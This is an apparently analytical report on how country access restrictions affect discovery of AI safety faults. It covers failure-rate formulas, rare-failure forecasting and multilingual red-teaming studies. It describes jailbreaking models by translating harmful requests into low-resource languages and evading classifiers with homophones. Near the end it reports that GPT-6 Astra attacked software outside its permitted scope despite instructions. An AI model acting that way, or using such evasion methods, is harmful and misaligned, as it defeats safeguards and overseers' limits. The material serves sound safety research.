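A hypothetical service has a billion uses a day. That size is realistic, since OpenAI's last disclosed figure for ChatGPT, cited in Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, is more than 2.5 billion messages a day. The other numbers are invented. The model fails once in 100 million uses, and one failure in 1,000 leads to a report that the developer recognises as a fault. The service then produces ten failures a day, and the developer takes 100 days on average to recognise a first failure.

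Now remove half the users at random. The service produces five failures a day, and the first recognised failure takes 200 days. But the number of failures up to that point is 1,000 in both cases, because half as many people are running into the fault each day for twice as long. With N uses a day, the general formulas are:

average wait in days = 1/(N × p × r)

average number of failures up to the first recognised one = 1/r

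The second formula does not include the number of users, so losing users at random delays discovery but does not raise the harm done per discovery. Better reporting reduces both the delay and the harm. If the developer in this example lost half its users but doubled r, its average wait would still be 100 days, with 500 failures instead of 1,000.

These figures are averages, and the actual wait varies widely by chance. Even with all the service's users, there is a one-in-twenty chance that the wait exceeds 300 days. The example also assumes that the developer acts on a single report. If it waits for ten similar reports, the average wait and the average number of failures are both ten times as large, but halving the users still changes only the wait.

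### When the extra time matters

A delay in finding a fault matters if the fault becomes harder to repair or more harmful in the meantime, which can happen when the developer trains a successor. Suppose the developer in the example starts to train its next model after 100 days, and that the new model will inherit any fault that nobody has found by then. The developer has a 63 per cent chance of finding the fault in time with all its users, and a 39 per cent chance with half of them. The smaller group also suffers fewer failures over those 100 days, about 390 on average instead of 630, so the harm from the restriction falls on whoever uses the successor. That harm could be serious if people use the successor for more dangerous work, such as running software unattended.

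Attackers may also find a weakness before an honest user reports it. Suppose attackers would need 200 days on average to find the fault and honest users would need 100. Honest users would then find it first two times in three. If a restriction removes half of the honest users and none of the attackers, that chance falls to one in two. If it also removes half of the attackers, the chance returns to two in three, though both groups would take longer to find the fault. The effect of a restriction on who finds the fault first therefore depends on whether it keeps out attackers as effectively as everyone else, and attackers have more reason than most people to get around it.

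The delay has little effect on safety when neither event is likely, as with a mildly annoying fault in a model that the developer will soon retire.

### A fault that only one country's users trigger

Restrictions do not remove users at random. They remove everyone in a country, and those people may run into faults that others do not. To allow for this, give each group its own number of uses, failure rate and recognition rate:

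recognised failures per day = N₁p₁r₁ + N₂p₂r₂ + …

An access restriction removes the excluded group's term from the sum. If a fault occurs only in that group, that term was the only nonzero one, so the developer will never see the fault, however many other users the model has. But the fault also harms nobody in that group, because none of them are using the model.

A second hypothetical example shows when the loss matters. One country accounts for 5 per cent of the billion daily uses, or 50 million. A fault arises there once every million uses, perhaps because the model misunderstands a local medical term. One failure in 1,000 again leads to a usable report.

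| Situation | Failures per day | Average wait for a recognised failure | Failures by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country has access | 50 | 20 days | 1,000 |
| It is excluded, and the fault occurs nowhere else | 0 | Never | 0 |
| It is excluded, but the fault occurs elsewhere once in a billion uses | 0.95 | About 1,050 days | 1,000 |
| It is excluded, but people there run copies at a tenth of the former volume | 5 | Never | No limit; 1,825 in a year |

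When the fault also occurs elsewhere, the wait grows from under three weeks to nearly three years. In that time, the developer could train several successors, or an attacker in any country could discover the term and use it on purpose.

If the country regains access after a year and nobody has repaired the fault, its users begin to suffer 50 failures a day, and the developer takes about 20 days to learn of the fault. Exclusion has therefore only delayed the harm by a year. The harm may be greater if hospitals have come to rely on such models by then, or smaller if a newer model lacks the fault.

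Downloaded copies are the worst case in the table. A hosted service would have received a usable report after about 1,000 failures. People running copies pass that number after 200 days and keep having failures, because the developer receives no automatic reports. The table assumes that these users send no reports, which is too pessimistic for a popular open-weight model with an active public forum. Even so, a restriction that pushes people from a hosted model to copies can do more harm than one that leaves them with no model.

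All these cases assume that r is the same everywhere. If the excluded people are unusually good at recognising failures, losing them also raises the harm per discovery. Suppose that, for the earlier fault that affects users everywhere once in 100 million uses, the country with 5 per cent of use has many skilled testers and recognises one failure in 100, while users elsewhere recognise one in 10,000. With the country included, the first recognised failure takes about 170 days and comes after about 1,700 failures. Without it, the first recognised failure takes about 1,050 days and comes after 10,000 failures. Losing 5 per cent of use therefore raises the harm per discovery sixfold. This is a much better argument against exclusion than the total number of users, but it depends on how many skilled testers live in the country and whether they could test the model in some other way.

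Access does not guarantee discovery either. If people in a small country use a model 100,000 times a day, a local fault that arises once in 100,000 uses would cause about one failure a day. At the same r of one in 1,000, the developer would wait almost three years, on average, to hear of it. Losing access to such a country may change little about what the developer learns.

### Where the users are

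How long a restriction delays finding a failure depends on how many users it removes. In September 2025 Anthropic began publishing each country's share of the use of Claude.ai, its consumer service. The United States led with 21.6 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Economic Research*. Wanyoike's *Where people use Claude AI the most* (2026), which draws on the same index, lists India second with 7.2 per cent, and Brazil, Japan and South Korea with 3.7 per cent each. India's share was 5.8 per cent in November 2025, according to Anthropic, and 7.12 per cent in May 2026, according to *India ranks second in AI usage* (2026) in the Indian newspaper Madhyamam.

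OpenAI's published figures, which run to September 2026, are harder to turn into each country's share of use because they rank countries by messages per person and leave out countries where OpenAI does not operate. In February 2026, according to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI's Second-Largest Market*, India had 100 million of about 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, or about 12.5 per cent. The United States accounts for 330 million messages a day, about 13 per cent of the total that Superlines relays.

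If a restriction removes a share s of use at random, the average wait is 1/(1 − s) times as long. Applied to the first example, with its wait of 100 days, the published figures give:

| Users removed | Share of use removed | New average wait |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Claude.ai | 3.7% | 104 days |
| India, Claude.ai | 7.1% | 108 days |
| India, ChatGPT (share of weekly users) | 12.5% | 114 days |
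| Everyone outside the United States, Claude.ai | 78.4% | 463 days |
| Everyone outside the United States, ChatGPT (share of messages) | 86.8% | 758 days |

By this measure, leaving out any one country other than the United States hardly lowers the chance of finding a failure. A rule that limits an American model to Americans would lower it much more. The figures somewhat understate that effect because foreign nationals living in the United States would also lose access.

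The shares describe only people who already have access, so they don't show how much use China or Russia would add. Anthropic's usage index allows a rough guess for China. It divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. China has a little under a fifth of that population, so with access and an index of 1 it would supply a little under a fifth of all use. Under that assumption, its absence makes the average wait for a fault that affects everyone nearly a quarter longer. The true figure could be well above or below this, since the index varies widely. In the update of 26 June 2026 it was 6.40 in Australia, 0.96 in Brazil, 0.63 in Mexico and 0.14 in Haiti, according to El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude*.

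### Number and variety

The shares measure how many uses a developer loses, but not how much those uses differed from the ones that remain. Australians use Claude about 46 times as much per working-age person as Haitians do. Losing Haiti would not measurably delay Anthropic in finding common faults, but it would end nearly all use of Claude in Haitian Creole, and failure rates differ between languages.

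The effect is easier to estimate for differences in what people use a model for. Madhyamam reports that Indians use Claude for mathematics and computer science at twice the global rate. India accounts for 7.12 per cent of all Claude use, so it would account for about 14 per cent of use in that field. Losing India would therefore make a fault in mathematical answers take about 17 per cent longer to find. The effect could be larger for ChatGPT. According to Free Press Journal's *India Leads Global ChatGPT Use For Coding And Data Analysis* (2026), Indians use it for data analysis about four times as much as the global average. If the comparison is with the average user, India would supply half of this use, and losing it would double the time needed to find a fault in data analysis. However, the article also refers to global medians, so this calculation may be far from correct.

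Small differences in how users word a question can affect the chance of a failure more than differences between countries in what users ask about. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 rewrite 309 harmful questions in 25 ways each, without trying to deceive the model that would answer them. They then estimated how likely several small open-weight models were to give a harmful answer. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B was estimated to give one about once in eight million attempts, compared with 28 per cent of attempts for a rewrite with much the same meaning. A tester would have to ask the original question about 23 million times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a harmful answer, but the rewritten one only ten times.

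This result supports the case for variety, since a million people who phrase a request alike can miss what a few who phrase it differently would find. The 28 per cent is for the most dangerous of the 25 rewrites, though, so a typical one would have changed the result less. The result also weakens the case for needing foreign users in particular, because the variety came from software and was all in English. A developer can easily generate rewrites in any language that its models handle well, but it is less likely to think of asking about a local medical term that none of its staff has heard of.

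### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

Developers can partly make up for a small number of users by estimating how often failures will occur before any appear. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this that uses the variation in a model's answers. A model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. The paper defines a query's "elicitation probability" as the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Even if a small test produces no failures, these probabilities show which queries were most likely to produce one.

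The method concentrates on the riskiest queries. It converts each elicitation probability q into a score, ψ = −log(−log q), and takes the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, gives reasons to expect these scores to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries:

ψ(n) = A + B × log n

Here ψ(n) is the score that only one query in n exceeds. The researchers fit A and B to the ten scores, extend the line to a much larger n, and convert the result back into a probability. They can thus use a test of 1,000 queries to forecast the probability for the most dangerous query among 100,000.

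The researchers tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result from 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer that only counted failures in the small test would often have found none.

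Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when every query has a different elicitation probability:

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ)

This becomes the formula at the start of the section when all the probabilities are equal. They found that the total risk could be high even when no single query was likely to produce the behaviour. Their forecasts of this total risk from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

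Most of the tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, because this takes much less compute than generating and checking whole answers. In a smaller test with whole answers, the researchers correctly predicted in 75 per cent of cases whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time. They never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and they did not study attackers who change their approach when it fails.

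For a divided market, the method's most important limit is that the test queries and the later queries came from the same source. The method can therefore compensate for a small sample, but not for one that lacks variety. A thousand queries from Canada support a forecast for 100,000 queries from Canada, but may be of no use for Vietnam. But a developer that could lawfully obtain a thousand realistic queries from Vietnam, from volunteers or a partner university, could learn something about its risks there without offering its product in the country.

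Later methods need fewer samples for each estimate. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They sample from the altered model and weight each harmful answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. They can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and match the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires the model's weights, and they tested it only on single questions to models that do not reason at length before answering.

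Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate rare failure rates by comparing a model before and after safety training. They calculate how the training changed the probability of each next word, then push the model in the opposite direction until the failure becomes common. They count the failures in this altered model and use the count to estimate the rate in the safety-trained model. With about 1,000 labelled answers, they estimated rates down to about one in 100,000, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate they measured directly. One failure they studied was writing code that compares two secret tokens in a way that can leak information through its running time. Sampling the model directly 2,000 times typically produced no such failure, which by the rule of three excludes only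 rates above 0.15 per cent. It took a few hundred thousand direct samples to show that training had made the failure rarer.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains an agent so that its worst failures are easier to forecast from a small set of tasks. During training, the researchers randomly divide the tasks into a small set for making the forecast and a large set that stands in for deployment. Both sets therefore have the same mix of tasks, so the training does not cover forecasts for users whose tasks differ from those in the small set.

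None of these methods would find a fault that nobody has thought to look for, because each starts from a definition of failure. Replaying real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, can reveal unfamiliar faults, but only in conversations like those the developer already has.

### What the formulas leave out

The formulas treat every use as a separate trial, but real uses come in clusters. A company's software may send nearly the same prompt a million times a day, and many people in one country may need the same help in the same week. Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude use found that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A developer that lost its American users in March could miss most of a year's evidence about faults in tax advice, and so find those faults much later than one would predict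 from those users' share of annual use.

Clustering also weakens the rule of three. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of uses by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of uses in a cluster and ρ is how strongly they resemble one another, from 0 to 1. With 100 uses per person and a ρ of 0.1, a billion uses are equivalent to about 92 million independent ones. A developer may therefore learn more from ten thousand new users in an unfamiliar setting than from ten thousand extra conversations with the people it already serves. Failure rates also change over time. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, though changes to OpenAI's instructions to the models explain some of this.

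Deliberate attackers vary their attempts until one works and then repeat it or sell it, so the failure rate p does not stay fixed. A weakness that arises once in 100 million ordinary uses may suddenly occur thousands of times a day. This can make the harm before discovery far greater than one would expect from 1/r. It can also speed up discovery, because a monitoring system can notice thousands of similar requests more easily than one strange answer.

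Finally, r may depend on the number of users. If staff can read only a fixed number of reports a day, more users make each report less likely to be read. Suppose the service in the first example already receives more reports than its staff can read. When it loses half its users, the chance that someone reads a given report doubles, and r rises from one in 1,000 to one in 500. The average wait stays at 100 days, but the number of failures before recognition falls from 1,000 to 500. Software that sorts reports and groups similar conversations lets staff handle more reports, but someone still has to decide which groups describe a real fault.

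## Safety failures that depend on language and place

The third premise is most plausible for faults that depend on a language or a place, since the remaining users may never trigger them. There are at least three kinds:

- Safeguards can be weaker in some languages. A model might refuse to explain in English how to prepare a poison, but answer the same request in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers.
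- Some content is harmful only in a local context. If a model names the South Korean province with the prettiest people, most foreigners will see a silly answer to a silly question, but Koreans may recognise a regional stereotype.
- Some misuse exploits local institutions. Fraudsters in India pose as police officers and hold victims under "digital arrest" on a video call until they pay. Indian law has no such procedure, but a model may not know that when someone asks it to write the officer's lines.

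Anyone with translation software can exploit a model's safety weakness in Igala, so the weakness endangers people who have never heard of the language. Testers anywhere can use the same software to look for it. Recognising a regional stereotype or a fictitious arrest in a model's output takes local knowledge, which is harder for a developer to obtain from outside the country.

### Refusals in less common languages

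A low-resource language is one with little text available for training a model. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach of Brown University in the United States reported in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* that translating harmful requests into such languages weakened GPT-4's refusals. The model gave harmful help with 79 per cent of the translated requests, compared with under 1 per cent in English. The first rate is high partly because the researchers counted a request as successful if it worked in any one of several languages. Both rates are for a model released in March 2023.

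Safeguards also varied between widely spoken languages at the time. *All Languages Matter* (2023) compares four popular models and gives an example of an answer that was safe in English but unsafe in Chinese. ChatGPT, the safest of the four, had the most trouble with requests that contain nothing openly violent but could lead to physical injury. A model needs some common sense to recognise the danger in such requests.

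In *The Language Barrier* (2024), researchers translated a standard collection of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers, then trained a model on the translations. Training in high-resource languages reduced harmful answers, but training in low-resource ones brought little or no improvement. A developer with many users in a low-resource language might therefore collect examples from them and still fail to reduce harmful answers.

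Later work suggests a fix that needs less local data. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that harmful requests could often still be distinguished from harmless ones in models' internal activity, even in languages where the models rarely refused. The researchers took the pattern associated with harm in high-resource languages and added it to the activity of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. Refusals in low-resource languages recovered, although the pattern had to be added more strongly for those languages. If larger models work the same way, a developer could close much of the gap with data from languages it already knows well, but it would still need speakers of the other languages to check the result.

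Few researchers were looking for such faults. For their 2025 survey, *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 papers published between 2020 and 2024 and found a large and growing imbalance towards English. Even widely spoken languages received little attention. They called for more measurement across languages, and *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) takes this up by comparing refusals by open-weight models in English and Somali. Market access alone is unlikely to correct the imbalance, since researchers neglected many languages whose speakers could already use the leading American models.

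### Measurements from 2026

Anthropic tests its models on harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that the model responded harmlessly to 96.34 per cent of these requests through the API without a system prompt, and to 98.54 per cent on claude.ai. In September, Anthropic reported 94.67 and 99.53 per cent, respectively, for Fable 5.1. These tests excluded the classifiers and other safeguards that normally accompany the models.

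Each figure combines all seven languages, so it could hide a weak one. Suppose that every language had the same number of requests and that all of Fable 5.1's failures occurred in just one. The harmless rate in that language would be about 63 per cent through the API and 97 per cent on claude.ai:

1 − 7 × (1 − 0.9467) ≈ 0.63

1 − 7 × (1 − 0.9953) ≈ 0.97

Under that assumption, the published figures rule out a large gap between these languages on claude.ai, but not through the API. Such an extreme concentration is unlikely, though. Anthropic attributes most of the difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to questions about illegal drugs. *Section 8*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's safety results, reports minimal differences between the same seven languages for an earlier model, Mythos Preview.

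Google reports multilingual safety only as a change between versions. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* lists an improvement of less than one per cent over Gemini 3.0 Pro in automated tests, but does not show how large the gap between languages was in the older model.

In January 2026 Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, published safety scores for American and Chinese models, including a test in 18 languages. Higher scores are better:

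| Model | Standard safety tests in text | Test in 18 languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 91.6% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88.1% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-VL (Alibaba) | 80.2% | 64.0% |
| Doubao 1.8 (ByteDance) | 82.1% | 51.8% |

All four models scored lower on the multilingual test, but the two columns report separate tests, so some of the difference may come from the questions rather than the languages. The 18 languages are mostly European and East Asian, and none is native to sub-Saharan Africa.

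In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) reports much larger gaps for West African languages. He gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, 14 harmful requests in each of five languages. It refused about 90 per cent of the requests in English, 55 per cent in Yoruba, 50 per cent in Igbo, 40 per cent in Hausa and 35 per cent in Igala.

These results are weak evidence of the size of the gap. With only 14 requests, the 95 per cent confidence interval around Igala's 35 per cent runs from about 16 to 61 per cent. The English requests were blunt, while those in the other languages often presented the same intention as folklore or history, so the framing may account for part of the difference. Faruna also identified refusals by searching for English phrases such as "I cannot", and acknowledges that this would count an unusually worded refusal in Yoruba as compliance. Even so, he documents at least one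 harmful answer in each of the four languages, and the model gave none of these answers to the English requests.

Researchers working on open-weight models still treat the gap as a problem. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), a study of how refusal works inside such models, describes the gap as most severe in models built around lower-resource languages, such as India's Sarvam-30B. If so, people who lose access to a foreign model and switch to a local one may get better Hindi or Tamil but weaker safeguards.

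The safety gap between widely spoken languages has probably narrowed on the best-protected hosted models, since Anthropic's recent figures would be hard to achieve if its models failed often in Arabic or Hindi. The trend for less common languages is unclear because none of these studies repeats the 2023 test on a current frontier model.

### Harm that depends on the place

The largest of these efforts to have local people find local failures took place in Singapore. In November 2024 the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the non-profit Humane Intelligence brought together 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries, including China. They looked for cultural stereotypes in four models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and AI Singapore's SEA-LION.

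Participants from each country first chose the biases that concerned them most. The Indian participants added caste to the organisers' list, and the South Korean participants added physical appearance. Each country's team then tested three of the models under code names, in English and a regional language. The organisers told them to write as ordinary users, not attackers.

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) states that participants flagged 2,209 answers and that trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them as failures. A single message was enough to elicit the failure in 86.1 per cent of those cases. Questions that framed a stereotype as praise, such as which Chinese city is the richest, were particularly effective at eliciting failures. A later online round with 308 participants from seven countries produced another 1,887 accepted failures.

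Regional languages accounted for 69.4 per cent of the failures in the first round. This figure does not measure how often models failed in those languages, and IMDA cautions that participants' fluency in each language influenced it. The other 30.6 per cent, or about 400 failures, occurred in English. A developer would not have found these by translating English tests into more languages, because finding them required knowledge of the place. However, stereotypes are a milder harm than instructions for violence, and the challenge did not test whether local specialists would also find more dangerous faults.

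In another IMDA challenge, held in 2026, more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tested whether apps built on AI models would leak data (IMDA, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, 2026).

There is less evidence about misuse that exploits local institutions. A group of government AI safety institutes has tested, in English and eight other languages, whether AI agents assist with fraud or leak sensitive information. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the participants adapted English test sets and then translated them. Tests made this way would cover scams that exist everywhere, such as fake invoices, but would probably miss a local scam such as "digital arrest" unless somebody who knew about it had added it.

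### Testing a country without selling there

A developer could answer the third premise by hiring speakers of the relevant languages, commissioning tests from local experts or translating its existing test sets. None of these requires selling its product in the country. Anthropic already tests in Mandarin and Russian, although it serves neither China nor Russia, and pays workers on data platforms to look for faults in its models.

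Before turning to agents, the same network of institutes tested models on a large set of translated prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The full set contained 699 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The institutes translated it from English by hand and by machine, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore ran the tests, a third AI model graded the answers, and people checked the grades.

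Annotators judged an average of 85.1 per cent of answers acceptable for one model and 73.7 per cent for the other. Every language came within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. Resistance to jailbreaks was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half the answers were acceptable for at least one model. Japanese and Korean have plenty of training text, so lack of data cannot be the whole explanation. Privacy results were worse in English than in some other languages, by up to 14 per cent for one model.

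Both models date from 2024, and the institutes ran the tests only once in each language, so the results are weak evidence about current frontier models. But the results show that testers can measure ordinary gaps between languages without records of real use.

#### Errors by automated graders

Testing many languages is expensive if people have to read every answer, so developers often use a model to grade them. Vij and colleagues found that their automated grader disagreed with human annotators on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. Disagreement was between 6 and 9 per cent in Farsi, French and Korean, and no higher than 5 per cent in the other four languages, including English and Kiswahili.

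In Japanese, the disagreement between the grader and the human annotator was larger than the gap between languages that the institutes were trying to measure. A developer that relied on this grader alone could have reported a gap that did not exist or missed a real one. Most often, the two disagreed because the model began with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway, which the grader accepted. In one case, somebody asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The grader approved the answer because it contained a warning, but the human annotator thought the detail encouraged the test.

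Faruna's search for English phrases could err in the opposite direction, by missing refusals. This problem is probably common, since Vij and colleagues observed that answers in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid direct rejections, which would seem impolite. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that tests that let a model write freely often confuse unsafe answers with basic failures of grammar. An incoherent answer in Telugu, for example, is neither useful to a criminal nor a refusal, and the institutes added a "not applicable" label for such cases.

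In their later test of agents, they used two automated graders instead of one, translated the graders' instructions into each test language, and kept human annotators.

#### Whose local knowledge

Hiring native speakers does not guarantee knowledge of the country. Canada's institute handled the Cantonese tests, and its translators wrote for readers in Hong Kong, but the annotators judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so the prompt could not test this under Canadian law.

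Machine translation also caused problems because the software often produced Mandarin instead of Cantonese, and a native speaker had to make extensive corrections. Neither language produced noticeably more unacceptable answers than the other, so the safeguards of these two models did not appear to be weaker in Cantonese.

The methods that developers could use differ in what they can find:

| Method | What it found | What it is likely to miss |
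|---|---|---|
| Translated test sets (Vij and colleagues) | Safeguards 10 to 15 per cent weaker at most, with jailbreaks the main weakness | Harms with no equivalent in the original language |
| Requests written directly in the local language (Faruna) | Harmful answers in four languages that few other researchers test | Anything outside one person's knowledge |
| Invited local specialists (IMDA) | 1,335 cases of cultural bias, about 400 of them in English | Harms outside the brief, and new ones that appear later |
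| Analysis of real conversations (Anthropic's Clio system) | Sexually explicit content that classifiers missed when users asked for it in translation | Faults in places with no users |

These studies tested different models for different harms, so their results do not establish which method is best. A direct comparison would need one model and one country where it is sold. Local testers would list the faults they found, and the developer would check how many serious faults in real conversations were missing from the list.

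Until someone does this, the case for substitutes is strongest for languages. A developer can hire a few hundred speakers of Hausa or Somali to test its model against a list of known dangers and see whether it refuses. Local specialists can also identify many stereotypes and sensitive subjects, as the Singapore challenge showed, though somebody has to invite them and decide what to test. Specialists from nine countries, including China, travelled to Singapore for the challenge, so a closed market need not prevent this kind of work.

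Commissioned tests are least convincing as a substitute for local deployment when the danger changes quickly. Criminals can invent a new scam the week after a test ends, and a developer with local users may notice a sudden rise in similar requests. A developer without local users could ask local banks or police forces to send examples, but it would have to maintain these relationships in every country it wanted to cover.

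A developer's user base can also influence tests that do not appear to depend on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safety tests based on difficult conversations from real use. Few of these conversations, or of those that OpenAI replays before a release, come from countries it does not serve, so problems there are less likely to be included in the tests for the next model.

### What each side of a closed market misses

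Many foreign users of Chinese models run downloaded weights, so Chinese developers don't get much of the evidence that American developers collect from their hosted services abroad. Chinese models may therefore have weaker safeguards in foreign languages.

The scores Ma and colleagues published fit this expectation only loosely. Both Chinese models, Qwen3-VL and Doubao 1.8, scored below GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in the multilingual test. But Qwen3-VL was only three points behind Gemini 3 Pro, which people use worldwide, and 12 points ahead of Doubao 1.8. The developers' budgets, training data and safety policies may explain these scores better than the location of their users.

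Open weights also partly make up for a lack of local customers. Anyone abroad can download a Qwen model, test it in Somali and publish the results, which Alibaba can read even if it has no customers in Somalia. However, published tests mostly cover faults that researchers thought to look for.

American developers can study Mandarin without access to China, since many people in Taiwan, Singapore and elsewhere speak it, but those speakers know less about the current habits of users on the mainland. Chinese internet users often replace sensitive words with similar-sounding ones to get past censors. A safety classifier trained on standard Mandarin might miss a dangerous request written that way. Darshini Ramiah, an IMDA spokesperson, warns in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* that safeguards that look robust in English can fail in Asian languages when users change script or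 adopt regional slang.

Some mainland users reach American models despite the restrictions, so developers may still see a little of this language, but these users are unlikely to be typical. Many of those OpenAI cut off in 2024 were programmers, and their conversations would reveal more about faults in code than about errors in advice on Chinese pensions.

An American developer that excludes China protects people there from its model's bad advice on pensions, but not from fraud committed with the model. A criminal in Southeast Asia can use it to write messages that impersonate a Chinese court, then send them to victims on the mainland. The victims, their banks and the Chinese police are the most likely to recognise the fake court order, but they are not the developer's customers and may have no way of knowing which model wrote the message.

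## Testing and security research across borders

Someone who knows a country's stereotypes or scams can look for them in a public chatbot. Testing whether a model can break into a company's network or help with a biological weapon takes rarer skills, and often access to an unreleased version of the model. Excluding a few dozen experts could therefore greatly weaken this testing, even if losing a million ordinary users would hardly affect it. The size of the effect depends on whether country restrictions keep such experts out, and whether the experts who remain can do the same work.

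### Who tests models, and what they need

Developers employ their own red teams, who can use a model before release, switch off its safeguards and, for some work, examine its weights. Developers hire these testers individually, so testers can come from countries where the company sells nothing. Their nationality may matter, though, because American export law can treat showing technology to a foreigner as an export.

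Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders for the faults they report. Anthropic opened one on HackerOne after the suspension of Fable 5. Participants can usually work with the public product or a test version of it, but they need an account, and the organiser must be able to pay them. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, HackerOne stopped paying researchers in Russia and Belarus because of sanctions.

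Academic researchers mostly work with ordinary accounts or downloaded weights. Trying to break a hosted model can violate its terms of use, and the provider may close the account. Longpre and colleagues, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), asked developers to promise not to punish good-faith research. Such a promise would not help a researcher in Beijing who cannot open an account.

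Private evaluators and government institutes often get deeper access. The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system. Government evaluators may receive a model weeks before release, with its safeguards off. In Britain and the United States, they depend on voluntary agreements with developers.

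| Tester | Access needed | What can keep a foreigner out |
|---|---|---|
| Company red team | Unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards; weights for some work | Export law on releasing technology to foreign nationals |
| Paid reporting programme | The public product or a test version | Countries the developer does not serve; sanctions on payments |
| Academic researcher | An ordinary account or downloaded weights | Countries the developer does not serve; licence terms |
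| Government evaluator | Unreleased models, often with safeguards off | The developer's refusal; a request from the developer's own government |

The first premise therefore holds for only some experts. An American developer that refuses customers in China loses the help of academics and bug bounty hunters there, but it can still employ a Chinese citizen on its red team in San Francisco. A rule based on nationality could exclude that employee too.

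### British tests of American models

Britain has no major AI developer of its own, but its AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, has tested most of the leading American models. Much of its published work in 2026 was about cyberattacks.

In April AISI tested Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 per cent of expert-level security puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, so AISI would not say whether the model could attack a well-defended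 one.

AISI then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a research company and has no deliberately planted attack route. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The typical successful run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra.

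These results do not mean that the models could break into any well-protected company. AISI had disabled their safeguards, no people were defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations use.

In another test, AISI gave OpenAI models a simulated security task and recorded whether they attacked software outside its scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra still did so occasionally after AISI clarified the limits in its instructions. The classifiers OpenAI designed to block such attacks were off, and the model may have behaved differently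 because it noticed signs of a simulation.

#### What the tests were good for

The results of testing and security research can make people safer by helping developers fix their models and helping everyone else prepare for what the models can do.

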